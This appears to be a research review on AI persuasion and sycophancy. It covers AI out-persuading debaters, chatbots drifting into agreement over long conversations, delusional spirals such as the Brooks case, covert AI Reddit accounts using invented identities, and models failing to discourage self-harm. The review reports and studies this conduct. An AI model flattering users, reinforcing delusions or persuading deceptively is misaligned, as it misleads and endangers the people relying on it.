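Comparing strategies does not show whether the flow of claims itself causes persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this by restricting the flow. They matched paid participants in live text chats with either an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person.

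The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters improved slightly, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

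The researchers also made a slower version of the AI, which had to write messages about as long as a debater's and take about as long to send them. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds to reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
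| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The restriction cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Conversations were almost as long with the restriction (6.4 turns) as without it (6.5), so the faster AI's advantage did not come from keeping people talking longer. People's ratings of the AI also changed as expected if it persuaded through information. Their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell by about half as much.

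The slowed AI's tie with the coached debaters fits this view less well than it first appears. Coaching raised the debaters' output by 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made only four or five. The slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or some other strength made up for having fewer. The number of claims still correlated closely with persuasion across all the groups, but this comparison shows that it was not the only thing that mattered.

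In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, a median of ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

Hackenburg and colleagues see some evidence against weakened scrutiny in how the effects faded. Attitudes that people form without much thought tend to fade faster, so if the AI had persuaded people by weakening their scrutiny, its effect should have faded faster than the humans' did. The AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans kept 5%. But the uncertainty around the AI's remaining effect of 1.9 points runs from 0.4 to 3.3, so it could have kept anywhere from 3% to 26%, and the humans' share is just as uncertain. The comparison gives no sign that the AI's effect was shallower, but the estimates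 are too imprecise to rule that out.

### The same arguments in a chat and on a page

If chatbots persuade through information, people should change their minds about as much when they read the arguments as when they discuss them. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) tested this with Americans who held a definite view on immigration. The aim was to move them closer to the middle of a seven-point scale. They either read a list of arguments, talked with GPT-4o, which had the same list, or talked with another participant, who could use the list and would earn a dollar for succeeding.

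The page of text did at least as well as the chatbot, and none of the differences between the three groups was statistically significant. Participants enjoyed talking with the AI most and felt that it addressed their concerns best, but this did not make it more persuasive. Conversation had no detectable advantage when the arguments were roughly the same, which suggests that its advantage in the British experiments came partly from the amount of material it contained.

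An earlier experiment by Walter, with 811 Americans and a six-minute chat about aid to Ukraine, also supports this view. People who talked with the persuasive chatbot enjoyed and trusted it less than others did a neutral one, but said it gave them more new information. Their views also ended up 0.39 points closer to the middle of the scale than those of the neutral group, and some of the effect remained a month later.

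In Walter's immigration experiment, the people who changed their minds tended to be those who said they had learned something, had come to see familiar facts differently or trusted the source. Enjoyment did not predict change once these were taken into account. But the link with learning was weak. People who reported 10 more points of learning on a 100-point scale moved only 0.024 points further toward the middle. In another regression, which adjusted for how extreme people's views were at the start, those who reported more learning ended up farther from the middle. People gave these ratings after the conversation, so some may have said they learned a lot because they had been persuaded.

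Persuasion through trust does not clearly support the information view. A person who trusts a chatbot may take in its claims and weigh them, but may also treat that trust as a reason to accept them without scrutiny.

Walter's transcripts pose a more direct difficulty for this view, because among people who talked with the AI, those who received more arguments changed their minds less. Walter suspects that the extra arguments were mostly padding. Users who refused to budge may also have drawn more arguments out of the chatbot, in which case the arguments themselves didn't reduce persuasion. An argument is also not the same as a factual claim, since one argument about wages can contain five statistics. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that a chatbot becomes more persuasive simply by continuing to argue.

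### Choosing whether to listen

Some sceptics doubt that AI persuasion is as powerful as it appears in these experiments, mainly because every participant had agreed to have the conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. He argues that AI has become good at this, but that getting people's attention in the first place is harder.

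*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that one campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. Of the voters contacted, 1.7% replied, and between 10% and 20% of those who replied kept talking for an hour or more. That is two or three of every thousand voters contacted. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls had predicted. The election result is weak evidence about conversation, because advertisements are not interactive and an election has too many causes to reveal a small effect from one of them.

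Linch (2026), in an article for the research organisation Forethought, gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and ranks AI between an average person and an average professional persuader. But Linch also describes a case of AI doing well outside a survey. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them, and the accounts outperformed about 98% of human users. The people on that forum had asked for arguments, so the case fits the sceptics' point about attention. It is poor evidence that information alone persuades, because the accounts also invented identities, including that of a rape victim.

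Ignoring a message is an easy way to resist it. This protects a voter who gets an unwanted text far better than it protects the woman with the melatonin, who opened the app herself and has been reading its replies for two hours. She is already paying attention, which the sceptics consider the hard part of persuasion. But attention to a companion does not guarantee attention to any particular argument. Velez and colleagues covertly inserted arguments into everyday chats for eight weeks, and these hardly changed opinions at all.

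### Too many claims to check

The evidence for the information view does not show whether a large number of claims persuades people because they weigh each one or because they cannot weigh them all, and more data of the same kind would not settle this. In the debater experiment, the unrestricted AI made 37 claims in about 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds, including the time people spent typing. Few people can judge statistics about housing or taxation at that rate. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to evaluate its claims and argue back.

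They also list several ways the number of claims could matter. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person. People might also treat the sheer number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. In the elaboration likelihood model, a number used this way is a cue, and it works best on people who are not scrutinising the claims. A message dense with information could therefore persuade people who think about it carefully or people who barely think about it.

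Overload is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the 2025 experiments, the average chatbot made 5.6 claims in about nine minutes, which most readers could keep up with, and it still moved opinions by 9.4 points. If overload plays a role, it probably contributes most to the extra persuasion achieved by the chatbots that make the most claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but the most persuasive instruction, which was to concentrate on facts, made some models much less accurate. Under that instruction, 62% of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims rather than a cause of the persuasion. Telling another model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of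 inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

People in the debater experiment did not seem to notice false claims, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had made things up. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could move belief substantially in either direction, and participants rated the ones that promoted the conspiracy as more informative. However, telling a model to use only accurate information made it much less able to promote a conspiracy.

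These people may have been misled even though they were still scrutinising what they were told, since a false statistic can seem like an excellent reason to someone who lacks the knowledge to recognise it as false. The woman could think hard about the claim that melatonin shuts down the body's own supply, see correctly that this would be a good reason to stop taking it if true, and still be misled. If this is how chatbots mislead people, a source she could check would help her much more than a rest.

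In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) found that participants argued back more when they were told an AI persuader was a person than when they knew it was an AI. This shows that how people respond to a message can depend on more than the information in it. But the effect cannot easily explain the AI's victory over the debaters, since nobody told those participants whether they were talking to an AI or a person.

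Separating the two views would require an experiment that varies the quality of the claims as well as their number. Petty and Cacioppo did this with printed messages in 1984, giving students either three or nine arguments, strong or weak, about a proposed exam. Students who would not be affected by the exam were in effect counting the arguments, and nine persuaded them more than three did, whatever the quality. Students who would be affected were judging the arguments on quality, so additional strong ones increased their agreement and additional weak ones reduced it.

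An experiment could test this view by having a chatbot make either 12 or 37 claims, all strong or all weak. If people weigh what they read, strong claims should keep their advantage over weak ones at 37, and extra weak claims should add little persuasion. If the number of claims overwhelms or impresses people, the gap between strong and weak should shrink as the number grows. Sending the same 37 claims slowly to some people and quickly to others would show whether speed matters apart from volume. The experiment with the slowed AI cannot settle this because it reduced the number of claims, the length of the messages and the speed of the replies all at once. It also lasted about 14 minutes, so even clear evidence from it that information persuades people would not show whether they still weigh the claims in the second hour of a conversation.

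## The view that long conversations lead user and chatbot to reinforce each other

The first two views treat the chatbot as a fixed source of claims and focus on what happens to the user. On the third view, the chatbot also changes, agreeing more and correcting less as the conversation goes on, so the user encounters very little to resist.

Suppose the woman, not the chatbot, brings up melatonin. At nine she wonders whether the pill is making her sleep worse, and the chatbot calls this perceptive. At ten she writes that the pill is ruining her sleep, and the chatbot suggests how it might be doing so. By eleven they have a theory that her doctor has missed for a year, though nobody has argued her out of anything.

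Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, divide this loop into four influences. The chatbot mirrors the user's beliefs, its agreement makes the user more certain, and the user's own earlier statements entrench the belief. The fourth influence is the chatbot's consistency with itself. A language model generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so once it has called an idea a breakthrough, that praise helps shape its later replies.

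This can happen even when the user is alert and careful. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a formal model in which even a perfectly rational user can become confident of something outlandish. A simpler calculation illustrates the idea. Suppose the woman starts with a 20% suspicion that the pill is to blame, and assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with her if she is right as if she is wrong. Four separate agreements then raise her confidence to 80%. If the chatbot would have agreed either way, she has learned nothing and should still be at 20%. Her reasoning was sound given her assumption about the chatbot, but that assumption was wrong.

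### How chatbots change over many turns

Chatbots seem to be more sycophantic in longer exchanges. *FIGS* (2026), a test in which the user writes five messages, found 6% of the sycophantic failures it cited in the chatbot's first reply and more than half in the last two. An even spread would put 20% in each reply. On medical questions, *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found sycophancy in 7.0% of responses in multi-turn conversations and 2.5% in single-turn ones, though one model, GPT-OSS-120B, stayed below 1% in both.

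These comparisons don't isolate the effect of length, because the simulated users also push harder or disclose more as the conversation goes on. Other experiments do isolate it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) placed 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words) of neutral analytical conversation before a question, and inappropriate agreement fell by 1.45 percentage points on average. Conversation that revealed who the user was raised it in 13 of 14 models, by up to 10.5 points. The experiment tested only one length, so a much longer neutral conversation might still have an effect.

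Two other studies support this view. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models tended to agree more when they had any context from the user, but adopted the user's perspective only when the context revealed the user's worldview. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an experiment by Prasad, with 80,433 trials on six models, in which the earlier conversation's lean toward agreement or correction mattered much more than its length. This fits the loop, in which early agreement makes later agreement more likely. It also means that what the woman and the chatbot said during their two hours matters more than how long they talked.

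#### Repeating a false claim fifty times

In a 2026 study in *Scientific Reports*, Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested whether chatbots would affirm a false claim if a user kept repeating it. According to Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, the researchers wrote 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", and repeated each one 50 times in a single conversation with each of seven models. The models affirmed the falsehood in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses.

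The average does not show the drift in GPT-3.5, the worst model, which affirmed 3 of the 100 statements at the first repetition and 18 at the fiftieth. Sometimes it agreed with a statement and then alternated between disagreeing and agreeing. Gemini 1.5 Pro affirmed falsehoods in 3.1% of its responses and the other five models in less than 1.5%. These figures slightly overstate how often the models agreed with the statements, because the researchers also counted responses that rejected the statement but introduced another serious falsehood.

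When the researchers showed the models their own mistaken responses in a new conversation, most models corrected them. That suggests the models already had the right information and that the original conversation had kept them from using it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, correcting none of its errors, but it had made only four in 5,000 responses.

All seven models date from early 2025 or before, and few people repeat one sentence 50 times. Newer models still give way, often without repeated pressure. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers disputed models' correct answers about the climate. All 15 models abandoned a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. If a chatbot yields that readily, the woman could have its agreement within minutes, and the rest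 of the evening's conversation would only reinforce it.

### What agreement does to the user

A chatbot that agrees too much will reinforce beliefs only if its agreement affects people. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, looked for this effect in spoken conversations. They asked 616 British adults whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. A control group recorded their opinions, while the others talked with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers told the model to maintain that feminism had gone too far in some conversations and not far enough in others, and gave it no position in the rest.

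The researchers counted a conversation as sycophantic if the model reinforced the person's opinion and avoided any real challenge to it. 98% of conversations were sycophantic when the model had no assigned position, and 87% were when it had one. The researchers found no detectable association between sycophancy and opinion change, and no sign that sycophancy pushed people further in the direction they already leaned. However, people in sycophantic conversations felt more aligned with the model, enjoyed the conversation more and found the model more persuasive.

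GPT-4o flattered nearly everyone, but it moved opinions in a way that mutual reinforcement does not predict. When it was not assigned a position, its arguments shifted people 0.37 points toward its own leaning, "not far enough", compared with the control group. The shift was largest among those who disagreed with that position. A chatbot that merely amplified its users' views would have pushed the two sides apart.

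This is evidence against the idea that flattery quickly hardens opinions, but it is weaker than it looks. Only about one conversation in ten was free of sycophancy, so the researchers had few to compare with the rest, and they did not assign sycophancy at random. The estimated effect was −0.05 points, with a margin of error of about half a point. People also tend to have settled views on feminism, which may be hard to shift.

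Experiments that did assign sycophancy at random found an effect. Myra Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), had people discuss a personal conflict with either a sycophantic chatbot or a less flattering one. Those who talked with the sycophantic chatbot were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the conflict. Steve Rathje and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), found that political conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and made people more certain of them. But all of these conversations were short, far shorter than the most worrying ones.

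### Chat logs from people who became deluded

One of those conversations lasted about 300 hours over 21 days. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman obtained the full transcript and described the conversation in *The New York Times* in August 2025. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT to explain pi. He then offered some thoughts about mathematics, which the chatbot praised, and he came to believe that he and ChatGPT had discovered a theory that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He contacted the authorities to warn them.

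Brooks kept questioning the theory and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, but it reassured him every time. He stopped believing the theory when he described it to Google's Gemini, which had not taken part in the conversation and told him it was almost certainly false. The reporters later had Gemini and Claude continue the original transcript from various points, and both went along with the theory much as ChatGPT had, even though Gemini had rejected it in a fresh conversation.

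Brooks's case is one of almost 300 collected by the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of 19 people, many of them from that group. The researchers used another language model to label the 391,562 messages, which were mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way. In 37.5%, the chatbot ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas, and in 21.2% it presented itself as sentient.

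The median conversation in these logs had 14 messages, but the average was about 82, so a few very long conversations account for much of the message total. When the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long as it otherwise did. Romantic talk may keep people chatting, or people who are already deeply involved may be more likely to start it.

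#### Measuring the loop

Mehta and colleagues used nearly the same logs to estimate how strong each of the four influences is. In their statistical model, every delusional message adds to a running total of influence, which then fades with each turn. The totals determine how likely the next message is to be delusional:

log-odds of a delusional message = speaker's baseline + Σ (strength × influence remaining)

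For each speaker, the sum has one term for the other party's earlier messages and one for the speaker's own. The last column below shows the average influence as a multiplier on the odds of a delusional message, so 1.5 means 50% higher odds.

| Influence | Strength | Turns until half has faded | Average effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
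| User on self | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on self | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

A user's delusional message strongly affects the chatbot's next reply, but the effect soon disappears. The chatbot's influence on its own later replies starts out weaker but lasts much longer. It also builds up, because the chatbots produced delusional messages about twice as often as the users did. On average, it was the largest of the four influences. A spiral may therefore start with sycophancy and continue because the chatbot stays consistent with its earlier replies.

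In their central test, Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their model, and the model fitted the logs significantly worse. This shows that the chatbot's messages help predict what the user will write next, but not that they cause it. Delusional messages would also cluster if user and chatbot stayed on one subject for an hour, regardless of who led the conversation.

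Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, came closer to an experiment, at least on the chatbot's side. They took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 of these users and had newer models write the chatbot's reply at each point, varying how much of the earlier conversation the models received. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and 41.1% of the time when they received 350 more messages. The user's message was the same in both cases, so the added conversation must have caused the increase.

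However, longer context did not make the models measurably more sycophantic. Another 100 messages did raise delusional content by about 4 percentage points and talk of a personal bond by about 6, after adjusting for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour.

Newer models generally produce less delusional content on the same material, but not all of them do. In the replayed conversations, GPT-4o produced delusional content in 50.3% of its replies, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4 and 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The replay could not show how the users would have responded to a more sceptical chatbot, because their next messages were already fixed.

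### How often this happens in ordinary use

Logs from a support group are not enough to estimate how common such conversations are. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, used automated classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week of December 2025. About 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up. About 1 in 2,100 contained signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of such beliefs.

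The conversations that risked distorting beliefs closely followed this loop of mutual reinforcement. Claude rarely invented the false belief. Most often it validated one the user already held, the user built on that validation, and the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Users seldom tested the belief against reality.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for cases where users surrendered their judgement to Claude. Some users asked it to rule on whether their partner was abusive, or sent messages it had written for them word for word. They kept asking for and accepting its answers, but in most of these conversations their deference stayed at the same level throughout, so a person can hand over a great deal of judgement without user and chatbot reinforcing each other.

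The rates are low partly because much of what people do with Claude, such as programming, offers little opportunity for delusion. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The number of people affected is unknown, since one person in a spiral may account for dozens of these conversations.

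Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm more favourably than the average conversation. Developers who train models on users' approval may therefore be rewarding the behaviour that leads user and chatbot to reinforce each other.

### Selected cases and the direction of cause

The 19 people in the chat-log studies came forward because they believed a chatbot had harmed them, or because journalists had already reported on them. Moore and colleagues also excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. The sample therefore includes only conversations that ended badly. Thousands of other people may have had equally long and flattering conversations without serious harm.

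Illness could also cause the long conversations. A person entering a manic episode sleeps little, talks a great deal and has grand ideas, and all three would show in a chat log even if the chatbot's replies were measured. People have long worked new technology into their delusions. A paper from 1919 described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that the delusions in their sample might have developed much the same way without the chatbots. They add that contradicting a delusion often fails, so a chatbot that disagreed might not have helped.

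These studies have no comparison group, which would settle much of this. It would be unethical to assign some vulnerable people to talk for weeks with a sycophantic chatbot and others with a sceptical one. Brooks's case is some evidence against illness as the whole explanation, since he had no psychiatric history and dropped the belief soon after another source contradicted it, whereas clinical delusions usually persist when contradicted. But it is one case, and reporters chose it partly because it was so striking.

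The evidence is stronger for some parts of the loop than for others. The replay experiment shows that a long conversation changes what the chatbot writes. The experiments by Cheng, Rathje and their colleagues show that a sycophantic chatbot can make people surer of themselves within one short conversation, although Frantzi and colleagues found no association between sycophancy and opinion change. The claim that such agreement can build a delusion over weeks still rests on the logs, which are consistent with it but cannot establish the cause.

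### What OpenAI has changed

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its chatbot's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting better at knowing when you need real human support* quotes the company's example, in which ChatGPT may point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI had already conceded that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion, and had introduced break reminders.

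OpenAI has since retrained its models. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that the update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI put the new model's reliability above 95% even in longer and harder conversations. The company also began routing sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. This routing may do little about delusions, since Moore and colleagues found no reliable difference when GPT-5.4 used more reasoning.

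OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a further update that addressed long conversations. ChatGPT can now draw on short notes about earlier warning signs, including signs from other conversations. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in tests involving suicide and self-harm and by 16% in tests involving harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so it is unclear how many failures remain. The notes also cover only self-harm and violence, so a user who happily but wrongly believes he has made a mathematical breakthrough would not trigger them.

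### Why preparing to resist may not help

In a reinforcing conversation, the chatbot agrees with a position that came from the user, so she has no opposing message to argue against and no reason to suspect it of trying to persuade her. An experiment that measured only whether people changed sides would miss the effect, because these users stay on the same side and become more certain or more extreme.

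Inoculation suits the first situation because it prepares people for arguments from the other side. The woman with the theory about her pill won't meet any opposing arguments in that chat. Preparing her to defend her opinions could even make things worse, since she would be defending a mistaken one.

The chatbot itself may give her some of that preparation. Moore and colleagues found chatbots explaining away evidence against users' beliefs. Suppose the woman mentions that her doctor recommended melatonin, and the chatbot answers that doctors rarely keep up with sleep research. She has now heard a weak form of the objection and a reply to it, which she can use when her sister raises the same objection the next day.

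A warning about sycophancy would address the right danger, but the user would also need somewhere else to check the chatbot's claims. Brooks took his suspicions to the same chatbot that had created the problem. Starting a new chat could help, since many models corrected their own errors in one, but it would help less if the chatbot stores information about the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a stored user profile alone increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models before any conversation began, by up to 21 percentage points.

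## Whether people argue back less against a chatbot

The three views lead to different expectations about whether people will argue back against a chatbot. If long conversations wear down scrutiny, people should argue normally at first when the chatbot disagrees with them, and less as the session goes on. If chatbots persuade purely through information, people should respond to the same argument in the same way whoever they think wrote it. If user and chatbot come to reinforce each other, they should rarely disagree, which leaves the user little to argue against.

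### The same replies from a "person" and an AI

Tomaino and Jung had people discuss a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. They told some participants that they were chatting with an AI and others that they were chatting with another participant. In fact, a language model instructed to argue for the opposite of each participant's view wrote all the replies, so the two groups differed only in what they believed about their partner.

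People who thought they were talking with an AI openly disagreed less. They used fewer negations and fewer words such as "but" and "however", and they gave fewer reasons for their own position. They also changed their minds more.

Tomaino thinks people argue less with an AI because they don't expect to persuade it. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person. Many said that an AI cannot really hold an opinion, or that its position is hard-coded. Changing someone's mind is satisfying, so people have less reason to argue with a machine whose position seems fixed.

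Arguing less then leaves people more open to persuasion, because arguing makes them think of reasons for what they already believe. Someone who prefers morning workouts might hear that evening exercise relieves stress, and reply that it's easier to get motivated in the morning. To write that reply, she has to find another reason for her own view. Fransen and colleagues would call this bolstering as well as counterarguing. Tomaino and Jung's measures cover both, so the results don't show which of the two protects people from persuasion.

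Three variations on the experiment support the explanation. When the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, participants argued with it more and its advantage over the supposed person shrank. The same happened when participants had the explicit goal of persuading their partner. The AI also lost its advantage when participants received a message they could not answer.

The result for the one-way message is the most informative of the three, because if people simply trusted an AI more than a stranger, the AI label should have made that message more persuasive too. The other two results have other possible explanations. People who are trying to win an argument have a reason not to give in, whatever arguments they produce, and an AI that people can talk out of its position may seem less expert.

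Whether people argue back also depends on the topic. Almost anyone can think of a reason to exercise in the morning, so participants who did not argue were mostly choosing not to. The woman with the melatonin may have no arguments to make, and telling her that the chatbot is open to persuasion would not give her any.

### Whether believing it is an AI makes people easier to persuade

Other research finds a weaker link, or none, between what people believe about their conversation partner and how much they change their minds. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment by Esther Boissin and colleagues in which a chatbot argued against people's conspiracy beliefs. It reduced those beliefs about equally whether people thought it was a machine or a person. Those who thought it was an AI wrote in slightly simpler and less varied language, which might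 mean they put less effort into their replies, but they were no easier to persuade.

The difference in subject could explain this. Boissin's chatbot used facts to counter a specific false belief, and facts may persuade people whether or not they argue back. When to exercise is mostly a matter of preference, so a person's own reasons may count for more.

Evidence is mixed on whether people respond differently when they guess that their partner is an AI. In the debates in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), participants who believed they had faced an AI had 37% higher odds of moving toward their opponent's position. That estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 3% to 83%, and people may have decided that their opponent was an AI because they agreed with it.

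Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found no such link. In one of their four experiments, people discussed reasoning questions with an advisor without being told whether it was a human or an AI. Those with human advisors could not tell, and 53% guessed AI. The persuasion success rates for the two guesses, 51% and 47%, were not detectably different. The comparison included only about 120 people, too few to rule out a modest effect.

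An AI label by itself seems to have little effect on how persuasive a chatbot is. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with one, and the experiment ruled out a difference larger than 3.7 points. But this is a poor test of Tomaino's explanation, because people who saw no label probably assumed they were talking with a chatbot anyway.

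People seem to argue less when they think they're talking to an AI, but this may not make them much easier to persuade when the conversation is about facts.

### Openness to opposing views from an AI

People might also argue less with an AI because they do not suspect it of trying to persuade them. *Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,116 people in total. In each, everyone read the same message that opposed their own position on a subject such as universal healthcare, vaccination or gun control. Some believed an AI had written it, and others believed it came from a human source.

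Readers thought the AI was less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading them than the human source, even when the human was a healthcare expert. The difference in perceived intent to persuade was about three times as large between ChatGPT and an expert as between ChatGPT and another participant. Readers of the vaccination and gun control messages were also more receptive to the opposing view, and more willing to share the message, when they thought it came from an AI. In the gun control experiment, these readers also felt slightly warmer toward people on the other side, rating them 40.5 on a feeling thermometer compared with 36.0.

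These readers could not reply, so a sense that arguing back is pointless cannot explain why they were more open. A one-way message from an AI had an advantage here but none in Tomaino and Jung's work, which may be because the two teams measured different things and compared the AI with different sources. Lu and colleagues mostly measured how willing people were to consider the other side, and call their evidence on attitude change preliminary. They compared the AI with a social media influencer and an advocacy group, whom many readers would expect to be pushing a position, while Tomaino and Jung compared it with an ordinary participant.

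Both results concern persuasion knowledge. An AI can seem to have no motive, so its readers may see less need to be on guard. In *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025), Tormala points out that the research did not consider whether the information was accurate. Being less guarded could help people understand their opponents, but it could also help misinformation spread.

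### When people do argue with an AI

People do not always trust AI. Research on "algorithm aversion" has found that they often prefer human judgement to a computer's, especially after seeing the computer make a mistake. They also argue more with an AI when they think it is on the opposing side.

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans who held a common economic misconception, such as the belief that every job an immigrant takes leaves one fewer for citizens. Each person had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which tried to persuade them of the view held by most academic economists. Before the conversation, some read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the opposing party. The strongest version of this message added true details about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive,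 Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi, whichever the reader would dislike.

The strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28%. Among people who had firmly held the misconception, 22% of those who saw this warning abandoned it completely, compared with 34% of those who saw none. A general notice that AI systems can be biased reduced persuasion less than either partisan warning.

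DiGiuseppe and Robison also had a language model compare each person's transcript with about 60 others, judging in each pair who argued more. People who received the strongest warning wrote more and argued more without becoming clearly more dismissive, which suggests they had not just stopped listening. However, the researchers did not assign people to argue, so the extra arguing may have protected their beliefs or may only have expressed their distrust.

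This is compatible with Lu and colleagues' findings. People seem to resist persuasion less when it comes from an AI because they assume the AI is neutral, and to become more resistant again when someone challenges that assumption. Even with the strongest warning, nearly three-quarters of the persuasive effect remained.

#### Knowing enough to object

Confidence seems to help people resist persuasion mainly when it comes from knowledge they can use against a bad argument. Jones and colleagues asked participants science, logic and probability questions, and then had an advisor try to change some of their answers. When a language model disagreed with people who had the right answer, its estimated success rate was 82% with those who were 50% confident and 60% with those who were 90% confident. Among people who had the wrong answer, the rate fell only from 83% to 77% over the same range. People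 who enjoy effortful thinking were also slightly harder to persuade.

#### Questions and silent objections

Arguing is also only one sign that someone is scrutinising a claim. Jones and colleagues used a language model to label what participants did in each conversation:

| What the participant did | With an AI advisor | With a human advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Opened by stating a position | 54% | 81% |
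| Opened with a question | 49% | 34% |
| Openly disagreed | 29% | 39% |
| Asked for evidence, clarification or a test of the logic | 51% | 42% |

People disagreed with the AI less often than with human advisors but questioned it more. Part of the difference may come from who took part, because the AI figures combine all four experiments, three of them with students, while the human figures come from one experiment with adults recruited online. The AI also wrote messages about four times as long as the human advisors' and used far more mathematics, which gave people more to ask about. Still, this suggests that some people who don't contradict a chatbot are examining what it tells them. The measures that Tomaino and Jung used would largely miss a question like "How do you know?", because it contains no "but" and gives no reason for the person's own view.

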